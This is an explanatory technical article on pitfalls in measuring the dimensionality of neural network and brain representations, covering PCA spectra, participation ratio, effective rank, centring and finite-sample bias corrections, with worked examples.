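# Pitfalls in measuring the dimensionality of neural network representations

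## What it means to count the dimensions of a representation

For each input, every layer of an artificial neural network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. A layer's activations for many inputs make up its representation of them. The dimensionality of a representation is the number of independent directions, or independent variables, that its activations use. This number is usually far smaller than the length of each activation. For example, a layer may produce hundreds or thousands of numbers for every word of a text, when a couple of dozen variables would be nearly enough to locate each activation among the others. Neuroscientists have counted dimensions in recordings of brain cells since the early 2000s, using much the same tools and facing some of the same problems in interpreting the count.

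### From a text to a matrix

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream, a picture that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use to lay out the whole architecture. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector $h$ at layer $\ell$ is

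$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}.$$

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 100 vectors of 4,096 numbers at each layer.

The activation matrix stacks the vectors from one layer, with one row per token and one column per unit. A "unit" here is any single coordinate of an activation, while Ferrando and colleagues reserve "neuron" for the values inside the feed-forward network. Each row is also a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per unit, so the matrix describes a cloud of points. Every measure of dimensionality describes the shape of such a cloud.

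The researcher chooses which rows go into the matrix. They can be every token of a single prompt, or one token from each of many prompts. In the second case it is usually the last token, because attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) used the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages, which gave a matrix of 483 rows and 4,096 columns for each language and layer of the language model Llama 3. Rows from a single prompt show how activations change over the course of a text, while rows from many prompts show how whole sentences differ from each other. Either choice will yield a "dimensionality of layer 16", and there is no reason to expect the two values to agree.

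### Variance, covariance and principal components

The oldest way to count directions is principal component analysis (PCA). For example, four tokens might give a pair of units the values (7, 9), (1, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 7). The first unit averages 4 and the second averages 6. PCA first centres the data by subtracting these averages, which gives the points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The variance of a unit is the average of its squared deviations. For the first unit that is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and for the second it is also 5. The covariance of the two units is the average product of their deviations, (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It measures how far the two rise and fall together along a straight line, and *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) treats its size as a measure of redundancy: if you know one unit, how much do you already know about the other? Here the answer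 is a good deal. The covariance matrix collects all these figures, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

PCA looks for a better pair of axes. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, put it, the method creates new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. Finding them comes down to finding the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiply $C$ by (1, 1) and the result is (9, 9), the same direction made nine times longer. Multiply it by (1, −1) and the result is (1, −1) again. The eigenvalues are therefore 9 and 1, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its own direction. The total is 10, as before, but 90% of it now lies along the first principal component, the diagonal on which both units rise together. (Some textbooks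 divide by one less than the number of points. That rescales every eigenvalue equally and leaves the shares alone.)

Strictly, these four points have two dimensions, since neither eigenvalue is zero. Neuroscientists often count the components needed to reach 80% of the variance, which gives one dimension; a 95% threshold gives two. The participation ratio, a popular measure that need not be a whole number, is about 1.2. These answers differ only because they reduce the same eigenvalues to one number in different ways. They can differ much more with 4,096 eigenvalues instead of two.

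### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

PCA also measures only straight directions, a limitation that no choice of threshold can fix. If points are spread evenly around a circle, a single number, the angle, locates each one, yet PCA finds two equally large components because the circle is equally wide in every direction. If the circle is bent out of its plane, PCA needs three or more components, although the angle alone still locates every point.

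Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use this ring to distinguish three quantities that share one name. The ambient dimension is the number of axes of the space, such as the number of recorded neurons in a brain experiment or the width of the residual stream in a language model. It is fixed before anyone collects data, so it carries no information about the data's structure. The linear dimensionality is the number of straight directions needed to hold most of the variance. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the surface, or manifold, where the data lie, however that surface bends. Terms vary between papers. Jazayeri and Ostojic call the linear kind "embedding dimensionality", while Chun and colleagues call it "global" and the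 intrinsic kind "local".

The neuroscientist Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, illustrates the same distinction with an article printed on a sheet of paper. The sheet is roughly a two-dimensional surface. When the sheet is folded into an origami crane, it occupies three dimensions, but anyone can unfold it again. PCA would readily find the crane's three-dimensional shape, which is needed to see that it has a wing on either side. Reading the article requires the flat sheet, which only a method that can follow the folds would recover.

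Perich's example from real brains is grid cells, neurons in a rat's entorhinal cortex. Each one fires at many places in a room, which together form a hexagonal lattice. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded many of these cells at once as rats foraged in a square enclosure. The group they pictured had 149 cells, so its activity at any moment was a point in a 149-dimensional space. PCA showed that the first six components held a particularly large share of the variance. Within those six dimensions, the points lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which is two-dimensional because two angles specify any position on it. Perich concludes that "what is the dimensionality of these cells?" has at least three valid answers: more than 100, about six, and two.

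The number six comes from a common model of grid cells. Theorists often treat an ideal grid cell as the sum of three plane waves running across the floor in different directions, and *Hexagons all the way down* does the same. Each wave requires a sine and a cosine, so three waves require six coordinates. Gardner and colleagues built an idealized hexagonal torus this way, using two angles to generate six coordinates. For comparison, they built a square torus, which needs only four. Both surfaces have an intrinsic dimension of two, so only the linear dimensionality distinguishes them. It would therefore be wrong to treat the intrinsic dimension as the true one and the linear dimensionality as a rough approximation to it.

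The three answers did not come from independent measurements. Gardner and colleagues settled on six components partly because the rat's position explained the later ones much less well. The torus showed most clearly when they discarded those later components first, so the answer of two depends on having already chosen six. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) also found, in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, that neural oscillations play a key part in whether the torus appears, although shifting spikes by about a tenth of a second did little to disrupt it.

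Gardner and colleagues identified the torus by counting holes. In all six groups of cells they tested, they found one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. Dimension alone could not have identified the torus, since a flat sheet and the surface of a ball are also two-dimensional. The team then argued that connections among the cells produce the pattern, because the same torus persisted when the rats moved to a different track and, in most groups, when they slept. A dimension of two is consistent with that mechanism, but equally consistent with many others.

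Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. They averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages traced a twisting curve in the space they span. The intrinsic dimension is therefore one (the count), while the linear dimensionality is six. A linear predictor recovers the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$) even though the model does not keep the count along a single straight line, so accurate linear prediction alone doesn't show that a representation is linearly one-dimensional.

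That study differs from most uses of dimensionality in two ways. First, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over everything except the count, which removed all other variation, so the six dimensions they found describe the count rather than the whole layer. Second, they intervened on the subspace. Deleting it hurt the model's predictions substantially only where a line break came next, and writing a different count into it changed where the model broke the line. Estimates for a whole layer include every kind of variation, so they are larger and harder to interpret. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) used a method based on distances between neighbouring points and estimated the peak intrinsic dimension of six models at about 19 to 22, though their ambient dimensions ranged from 768 to 2,048. No one has identified those 20 or so variables.

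### The quantity, the estimator and the number

All of these dimensions are unambiguous for an ideal ring, but not for a finite, noisy set of points. A phrase like "layer 16 has dimensionality 40" blurs the distinction between the quantity a researcher wants to know, the estimator, and the estimate. The quantity could be, for example, the participation ratio of the layer's activations over all the English sentences the model might ever receive. Nobody can run all of those, so the researcher chooses an estimator, a rule that turns a finite activation matrix into a guess at the quantity, and applies it to one sample of perhaps a few hundred sentences to get the estimate of 40.

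Chun and colleagues treat the recorded activations as a random sample from a matrix with infinitely many rows and columns. In brain recordings, both the stimuli and the neurons are sampled, but in a language model only the inputs are, because every unit can be observed. Researchers usually apply the formula that defines dimensionality directly to the sample, which gives a badly biased estimate when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues derive a different estimator for the same quantity. When they kept only a tenth of the Llama 3 sentences, the usual estimate was much too low. Two published dimensionalities may therefore differ because the networks differ, or only because the estimators or sample sizes do.

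A better estimator does not help if it estimates the wrong quantity. Chun and colleagues point out that centring the matrix by column means and centring it by row means define dimensionalities that are generally unequal, even with unlimited data. The population of inputs is also part of the definition. Perich observes that early brain recordings were probably bound to show low dimensionality because typical laboratory tasks are so constrained, and that activity in the motor cortex looks higher-dimensional when the animal makes a broad range of movements. Similarly, a few hundred prompts written to one template cover only a narrow range of a language model's inputs.

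### Why researchers count, and what they can conclude

Researchers measure dimensionality partly for practical reasons. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how networks arrive at their outputs, face millions of activations. Dimensionality summarizes a layer in one number that needs no labels and that they can plot against depth or compare between models. There are also theoretical reasons to think the number is meaningful. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what information a population of neurons encodes, while linear dimensionality reflects how the population processes it. On their account, spreading information over more directions makes it easier for a weighted sum to pick out one variable without interference from the rest, but spreading it over too many can hurt generalization. They present this as a source of hypotheses and concede that direct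 evidence for such readouts in the brain is lacking. Chun and colleagues are also motivated by safety. Simple linear classifiers trained on a model's middle layers can tell harmful text from harmless text, and how well classes can be separated linearly depends partly on dimensionality.

Anyone who uses a dimension estimate needs to know how much it depends on how it was measured. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent near and distant futures, applied several measures to the same residual streams. In most of the models, the intrinsic dimension, estimated from each point's two nearest neighbours, fell with depth, while the global effective rank, a soft count of straight directions, rose. A researcher who computed only one of these could have confidently concluded that the network compresses its representation with depth, or that it expands it, depending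 on the measure chosen.

Another question is what conclusions a sound measurement supports. Many papers go from "this layer has fewer dimensions" to a claim about how the network computes something. That inference assumes, among other things, that later layers use the directions in which activations vary most. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested this assumption on six language models and found that it did not hold. It also measured how many dimensions each token needs to preserve the model's prediction, choosing directions by their effect on the output rather than by their variance. Eight dimensions were enough for 34% of tokens, but even 128 were too few for 39%, and rare tokens tended to need more. An average over these two groups is well defined but describes hardly any token in either.

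## Dimensionality read from a PCA spectrum

The eigenvalues that PCA finds, in descending order $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$ with $n$ the ambient dimension, make up the spectrum of a layer. Most linear measures of dimensionality need only each component's share of the total variance:

$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n}.$$

### The measures

The strict rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, so a component with a billionth of the variance counts as much as the first. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on how one brain area drives another, gives the example of a model whose rank is 10 although two dimensions carry 95% of its variance. Real activations almost never produce an exact zero, so their rank is usually the number of units, or one less than the number of rows if that is smaller.

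The variance-threshold method takes the dimensionality to be the smallest $k$ such that $p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge \theta$, where $\theta$ is typically 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. Each component up to the cutoff counts as one, and the rest count as zero. When $\theta$ is high, $k$ depends mainly on how slowly the small eigenvalues decay.

The participation ratio (PR) has no cutoff:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

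If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the PR is $D$, the same as the strict rank. Chun and colleagues point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank to $D+1$ but barely changes the PR. Squaring each component's share of the variance makes small components negligible. One component with 10% of the variance adds 0.01 to the sum in the denominator, while a hundred components with 0.1% each add only 0.0001 in total, even though they hold the same amount of variance.

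The entropy-based effective rank replaces the squares with logarithms:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The sum in the exponent is the Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the result is when you draw component $i$ with probability $p_i$. Its exponential is the number of equally likely components that would have the same entropy. The hundred small components add 0.69 to the entropy and the single 10% component adds only 0.23, the reverse of the earlier comparison, so the effective rank is far more sensitive to the tail of the spectrum.

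Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that these measures belong to one family, built on a generalized entropy due to Rényi:

$$N_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the strict rank, $q \to 1$ the effective rank, $q = 2$ the PR, and $q \to \infty$ gives $1/p_1$, which depends only on the largest eigenvalue. A larger $q$ gives more weight to the large eigenvalues, so the four measures always fall in that order, from highest to lowest. Del Giudice recommends the effective rank for general use and the PR as a cautious lower figure. He also warns against picturing the result too literally. An ellipsoid with three unequal axes can have an effective rank of exactly 2 without looking like a flat disc.

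Parallel analysis compares the PCA eigenvalues of the data with those of shuffled data. The researcher shuffles each column of the activation matrix separately, which preserves each unit's values but breaks its relation to the other units, and then runs PCA on the result. After many shuffles, the researcher keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed either the mean or the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues at the same position. Each component kept adds one to the count, however far its eigenvalue exceeds that threshold. Del Giudice ranks the method among the best rules for choosing how many components to keep, but adds that it can undercount when the underlying factors are strongly correlated, and that small fluctuations in the data can change the count.

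None of these measures depends on the overall size of the cloud, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same constant leaves them unchanged. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, collected 50 responses from each of 15 models on each of 12 topics and turned them into vectors. Within a single model, responses about time were the most tightly packed of the 12 topics but had the highest PR, because their small differences were spread across many directions.

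### One spectrum, many answers

Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and its eigenvalues are proportional to $1/i$, so the second is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and so on. This power law is fairly realistic. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) reports that the eigenvalues for feed-forward activations in Llama-type models typically fall off as $1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between about 1.1 and 1.3, slightly faster than in this example.

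The eigenvalues sum to 8.895 and their squares sum to 1.645, so the PR is $8.895^2/1.645 \approx 48$. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p_i = \ln 8.895 + \ln i$ weighted by the shares $p_i$. The weighted average of $\ln i$ is 3.881, so the entropy is $2.186 + 3.881 = 6.066$ after rounding, and the effective rank is about 431. Reaching 90% of the variance takes about 1,683 components, 95% takes 2,626 and 99% takes 3,748. The strict rank is 4,096.

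The result of parallel analysis depends on the number of tokens and the variance of each unit, as well as on the spectrum. With unlimited tokens and equal variances, shuffling makes every eigenvalue equal to the average, 0.00217, and 460 of the original eigenvalues exceed it.

Two changes to the spectrum make the differences in weighting easier to see. The first sets the smallest 2,048 eigenvalues to zero, which removes about 8% of the variance. The second doubles only the largest eigenvalue.

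| Measure | $1/i$ spectrum | Smaller half removed | Largest doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rank | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 1,683 | 902 | 1,523 |
| Parallel analysis (simplest case) | 460 | 499 | 413 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 431 | 281 | 282 |
| Participation ratio | 48 | 41 | 21 |
| $1/p_1$ | 8.9 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The effective rank falls by almost exactly the same amount in both cases, although one change affects only the tail and the other only the top. The participation ratio falls by a seventh when the tail changes and by more than half when the top changes. Removing half of the dimensions even increases the number that parallel analysis finds, because removing the small eigenvalues lowers the average that the others must exceed.

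A PR of 48 in one paper and a 90% count of 1,683 in another could therefore describe the same layer. The two numbers are different statistics and can't be compared directly. Similarly large gaps occur in measured activations. In the widest version of a 250-million-parameter model that Jha and Reagen trained, the median layer had a PR of 80 and an effective rank of 1,777.

The term "effective rank" refers to several different quantities. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for the entropy formula applied to the singular values of a matrix. The singular values of a centred activation matrix are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so they decay more slowly, and the $1/i$ example then gives about 3,139 instead of 431. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the PR. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) notes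 that in statistics the term usually means the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is $1/p_1$. An "effective rank" reported for this example could therefore be 3,139, 431, 48 or 8.9. The PR also has conflicting labels, since Jha and Reagen call it a "hard" rank and Chun and colleagues call it a "soft" count.

### What the first component fixes

The share of the first component, $w = p_1$, sets firm limits on the PR. No share is larger than $w$, so replacing one factor of $p_i$ in each square by $w$ can only increase the sum:

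$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le w \sum_i p_i = w.$$

The same sum includes $w^2$ itself, and no term in it is negative, so it is at least $w^2$. Taking reciprocals gives

$$\frac{1}{w} \le \mathrm{PR} \le \frac{1}{w^2}.$$

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) prove the same inequality in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, which studies when a regression can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. The PR equals the lower limit when all nonzero eigenvalues are equal. It approaches the upper limit when the variance outside the first component is spread thinly over very many directions.

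In the $1/i$ example $w$ is 11.2%, so the PR must lie between 8.9 and 79. This range narrows quickly as the first component's share of the variance grows. At $w = 0.5$ the PR is between 2 and 4. At $w = 0.9$ it is between 1.11 and 1.23, regardless of how the remaining variance is spread over the other 4,095 components. A very low PR may therefore show only that one direction has a very large variance.

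The effective rank has no comparable ceiling. If one component accounts for half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, the PR is just under 4 but the effective rank is 128. As a single direction comes to dominate a layer, the PR must fall sharply, while the effective rank may stay in the hundreds for some time.

### Centring

All of this assumes that the researcher has subtracted the mean activation, as PCA normally requires. Skipping that step changes what the eigenvalues measure. They then describe how far the points lie from the origin, instead of how far they lie from one another. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $C$ the covariance matrix, the uncentred matrix is

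$$M = C + \mu\mu^{\top}.$$

The extra term adds one direction, that of the mean, with a weight equal to the mean's squared length.

The four tokens of the earlier PCA example, whose mean is (4, 6), have a centred PR of 1.22. Without centring, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 24 \\ 24 & 36 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 21 & 28 \\ 28 & 41 \end{pmatrix},$$

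with eigenvalues of about 60.7 and 1.3. The first component's share rises from 90% to 98%, and the PR falls to 1.04. The leading direction has also swung away from the diagonal, along which the tokens differ most, and now points nearly at the mean.

This effect can be extreme in high-dimensional activations. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is at least the squared length of the mean. If the mean accounts for 90% of the average squared length of the activations, the bounds above keep the uncentred PR below 1.24, even if the tokens vary in a thousand directions. Omitting the centring can also raise the PR. Points on a line that misses the origin have a centred PR of 1 and an uncentred PR of up to 2.

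*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centred its vectors for this reason. Without centring, the values were smaller because the mean direction dominated the spectrum, but the main comparison between prompts still held. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compute an entropy from $ZZ^{\top}$, the matrix of dot products between activations, and their definition has no centring step. They find that the entropy dips in the middle layers of language models trained to predict the next token, and they interpret the dip as compression. On an uncentred spectrum, a dip could mean either that the tokens have become more alike in how they vary or that the mean has grown longer while the variation around it stayed the same, and only a centred spectrum can distinguish these two cases.

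### Why no threshold is natural

Some spectra have an obvious dimensionality. If three eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, any reasonable threshold gives three, and if the large ones are about equal, the PR is also close to three. The $1/i$ spectrum has no such gap. Each doubling of the number of components adds about the same share of the variance (7.5% from 10 to 20, and 7.8% from 1,000 to 2,000), so there is no natural cutoff.

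Researchers often count the components before the "elbow", the point where a plot of the eigenvalues against their rank seems to bend. The $1/i$ spectrum still seems to have an elbow, but its position depends on how many components are plotted. If the elbow is defined as the point farthest below the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, it falls at component $\sqrt{N}$ on a plot of the first $N$ components. That is component 10 for the first 100 components and component 64 for all 4,096.

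Jha and Reagen see a sharp transition in power-law spectra near $\alpha = 1.2$, between variance that is spread too thinly and variance that is packed into a few directions, but their own figures look smoother. With 3,072 dimensions, the first 10% of components hold 55% of the variance at $\alpha = 0.8$, 73% at 1.0, 87% at 1.2 and 97% at 1.5. The share rises no faster around 1.2 than it does between 0.8 and 1.0.

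Many authors use the PR to avoid choosing a variance threshold. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) adopts it in place of an arbitrary cutoff such as 95%, and Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, call it a more natural definition. The PR does remove the threshold, and a measure that changes smoothly is easier to work with. But it still depends on a choice, the exponent 2 in Rényi's family. In the $1/i$ example, changing that exponent to 1 raises the dimensionality from 48 to 431. The PR also doesn't correspond to a fixed share of the variance. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the leading components, counted up to the PR, typically held 70–80% of the variance, whereas the first 48 in the $1/i$ example hold only half.

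### Dividing by the width

Dividing dimensionality by the ambient dimension does not generally give a fair comparison between models of different widths, because for most spectra dimensionality does not grow in proportion to width when nothing else changes. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) uses this ratio to compare 58 models, with a component count based on cosine similarity as the dimensionality. The ratio looks like the fraction of the available space that a model uses, but it can change with width alone.

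If two models have the same $1/i$ spectrum but different widths, the wider one appears to use a smaller fraction of its space, by an amount that depends on the measure. Between a width of 768 units and one of 4,096, the PR rises from 32 to 48 but falls from 4.1% to 1.2% of the width. The effective rank falls from 20% to 11% of the width and the 90% count from 49% to 41%, while the strict rank stays at 100%. The distortion is greater for steeper power laws, where Recanatesi and colleagues show that the PR settles at a value that depends only on the exponent. For $1/i^2$ that value is 2.5 at any large width, so a model ten times wider will seem to use one-tenth as large a fraction of its space.

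Jha and Reagen found the same disagreement in trained networks when they varied the width of the feed-forward layers and kept the rest of the design fixed. In their 250-million-parameter model, widening these layers from 768 to 6,144 units raised the PR from 20 to 80 and the effective rank from 221 to 1,777. As a share of width, the PR halved from 2.6% to 1.3%, while the effective rank stayed at 29%. The PR varied erratically at intermediate widths, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the fitted trends went in the same direction in all three model sizes. Jha and Reagen infer that widening these layers mostly adds directions with very little variance. They needed both measures to see this. From the PR ratio alone, they could have concluded that wider layers leave more of their space unused, and from the effective-rank ratio alone that wider layers use the same share of it.

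## How the number of tokens biases the estimate

The preceding examples assumed an exact spectrum, but researchers have to estimate the spectrum from a finite number of inputs, and too few inputs make the PR too low. Suppose a layer uses thousands of directions equally and a researcher records ten activations from it. Those ten vectors will be nearly perpendicular, and their PR will be close to nine, a value determined almost entirely by the number of recordings.

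### Where the bias comes from

The arithmetic is simplest when every row of the activation matrix has length 1 and the population mean is zero, which makes centring unnecessary. For $P$ rows $x_1, \dots, x_P$, the eigenvalues then sum to 1, and the reciprocal of the PR is the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2.$$

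Of these $P^2$ pairs, $P$ match a row with itself. Each row has length 1, so its dot product with itself is 1, and these self-pairs add $1/P$ to the average squared dot product for any layer. The other pairs compare different inputs, and if the inputs are independent, their squared dot products average $1/\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}$. A larger overall average means a smaller PR, so the self-pairs lower the estimate.

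The bias is also visible in the eigenvalues. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) notes that a small sample overestimates the large eigenvalues of a covariance matrix and underestimates the small ones. If the population has 100 eigenvalues, all equal to 1, and the sample has 100 inputs, random-matrix theory predicts sample eigenvalues from about 0 to about 4. Their average is still 1, but the spread cuts the PR from 100 to 50. The paper uses a standard correction called shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with one whose eigenvalues are all equal, in proportions set by cross-validation. Shrinkage counteracts the spread, but the PR then depends on those proportions.

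Chun and colleagues derive a law that covers sampled units as well as sampled inputs. With $P$ inputs and $Q$ units,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\right] \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The three quantities combine like electrical resistances in parallel, so the smallest has the most influence on the result. Every unit in a language model is visible, so the $Q$ term drops out. A true PR of 500 is then estimated as about 44 with 48 inputs, 246 with 483 and 476 with 10,000.

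| True PR | 50 inputs | 483 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 33 | 83 | 99 |
| 500 | 45 | 246 | 476 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 326 | 909 |

With 50 inputs, true values of 100 and 1,000 are estimated as 33 and 48, which hides most of the tenfold difference. The study of the "artificial hivemind" had samples of this size, collecting 50 responses for each model and topic. Small samples also bias the other linear measures. After centring, 48 inputs leave at most 47 nonzero eigenvalues, so the estimated effective rank of the $1/i$ example could not exceed 47, although the true value is 431.

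A researcher needs about nine times as many inputs as the true PR to measure it to within 10%, so the required sample size depends on the value being measured. The law can be solved for the true PR, but with few inputs the result is extremely sensitive to small changes in the measured PR. Given 48 inputs, measured values of 43, 44 and 45 imply true values of 413, 528 and 720.

The law also assumes that $P$, $Q$ and the true PR are all large, that the draws are independent, and that all rows have about the same length and all columns do too. Its derivation ignores centring. For rows of unequal length, Chun and colleagues multiply $P$ by a factor $\psi$, which is the square of the mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of the length. If one row in a hundred is ten times as long as the rest, $\psi$ is about 0.04 and 483 rows count as only 19. The uncorrected law therefore fails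 when massive activations make the rows of a few tokens far longer than the rest.

### Leaving out the self-pairs

Since the bias comes from matching rows with themselves, Chun and colleagues average only over pairs of different rows. Without centring, this gives

$$\frac{\text{average of } |x_i|^2\,|x_j|^2}{\text{average of } (x_i\cdot x_j)^2} \qquad \text{over all } i \ne j.$$

Centring the data brings back some of the bias, because the sample mean is computed from every row and subtracting it makes each row depend on all the others. Chun and colleagues therefore expand the centred formula into averages of products that involve up to four rows, and compute each average only over combinations in which all the rows differ.

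Their result is algebraically the same as a simpler recipe. Take four different rows, let $d$ be the first minus the second, and let $d'$ be the third minus the fourth. The unknown mean cancels in both differences. Then

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{row}} = \frac{\text{average of } |d|^2\,|d'|^2}{\text{average of } (d\cdot d')^2},$$

where the averages run over every choice of four different rows.

The four tokens of the earlier PCA example, (7, 9), (1, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 7), can be split into two pairs in three ways. The first split gives the differences (6, 6) and (2, −2), which are perpendicular. The second gives (2, 4) and (−2, −4), and the third gives (4, 2) and (−4, −2), both with a dot product of −20. The products of the squared lengths are 576, 400 and 400, and the squared dot products are 0, 400 and 400. The corrected PR is the ratio of their sums, 1,376/800 = 1.72, while the usual formula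 gave 1.22. Four points are far too few for either figure to be reliable, but the correction raises the estimate, as expected.

The column correction follows the same logic. Each dot product is a sum over units, and squaring it multiplies each unit's term by itself and by the others. When the units are a sample, those self-products create the $1/Q$ term, so the column version leaves them out. A third version, the two-way version, leaves out both kinds of self-product. For a language model, the row version is the natural choice because the aim is to measure dimensionality over the units the model has. The two-way version treats those units as a sample from an infinite population, so a layer with a PR of 446 over its 4,096 units would get a value of about 500.

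A set of 483 rows contains more than two billion groups of four, so looping over them directly would be slow. Chun and colleagues instead compute ordinary sums over all rows and subtract the terms that use the same row more than once. The computing time then grows at the same rate as for the uncorrected PR.

A small bias remains because the numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio generally is not. This bias grows in proportion to the true PR, while the bias that the correction removes grows roughly with the square of the true PR. The remaining bias vanishes to leading order in some symmetric cases, such as when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the similarity between two inputs depends only on the angle between them.

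### How the correction performed

Chun and colleagues first tested their estimator on artificial data. They multiplied random 50-dimensional inputs by random 50-dimensional weights and added a little noise, so the true PR was 50. They varied the number of inputs while keeping 100 units, then varied the number of units while keeping 200 inputs. At 200 inputs and 100 units, the law predicts an uncorrected PR of about 29. The two-way estimator stayed close to 50 over wide ranges, with a slight error when there were very few inputs or units.

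They then tested the estimators on four datasets recorded while animals or people viewed natural images: calcium imaging of mouse visual cortex, electrode recordings from two areas of macaque visual cortex (V4 and IT), and brain scans of human IT. They repeatedly discarded images or recording units at random and recomputed the PR. In all four datasets, the two-way estimator changed least and the uncorrected PR was the most biased.

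Nobody knows the true dimensionality of these recordings, so this test measures stability rather than accuracy, and an estimator can be stable at the wrong value. For example, the row-corrected version hardly changed as the number of images varied, but the value it settled on depended on how many neurons were in the sample. The evidence that the two-way version settles on the correct value comes from the artificial data, which were generated by a simple linear model.

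The Llama 3 test used 483 sentences per language from FLORES+, a translation dataset. As expected for a language model, the column correction made almost no difference. The column version performed as poorly as the uncorrected PR, and the row version performed as well as the two-way one. Chun and colleagues also plotted the PR of every layer using only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The uncorrected values were much too low, but the profile kept its overall shape, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. The corrected profile showed finer differences between layers that the uncorrected one had flattened.

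The law explains why the shape remained. For a fixed number of inputs, the measured PR always rises with the true PR, so the layers stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink. With 48 sentences, true values of 100 and 500 are measured as 32 and 44. The measured PR can therefore still identify the layer with the highest true PR, provided that the same inputs give the same effective sample size in every layer. The effective sample size can differ if some layers have rows that vary more in length or tokens that depend more strongly on one another.

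### Noise pushes the other way

Random noise raises the PR because it adds variance in every direction. Suppose a layer of 768 units has 100 directions with a variance of 1 and no variance elsewhere. If noise adds 0.02 to the variance of every direction, the PR rises from 100 to 128, even though the noise makes up only 13% of the total variance.

A language model run twice on the same text gives the same activations apart from rounding error, so noise of this kind usually enters when researchers average activations. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model from eight random seeds and built a table for each layer. Each row is the average state that one token produces across a set of contexts. Because the number of contexts is limited, each average retains some error, which Oskin treats as roughly equal in all directions, with a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, where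 $\sigma^2$ measures how much a token's state changes with context and $n$ is the number of contexts.

The error differs between models, which makes comparisons risky. Across the eight seeds, $\sigma^2$ varied by a factor of 700, and Oskin expects it to be larger in better models, whose representation of a token depends more on context. Without a correction, the better model could therefore appear to have extra dimensions that are only noise.

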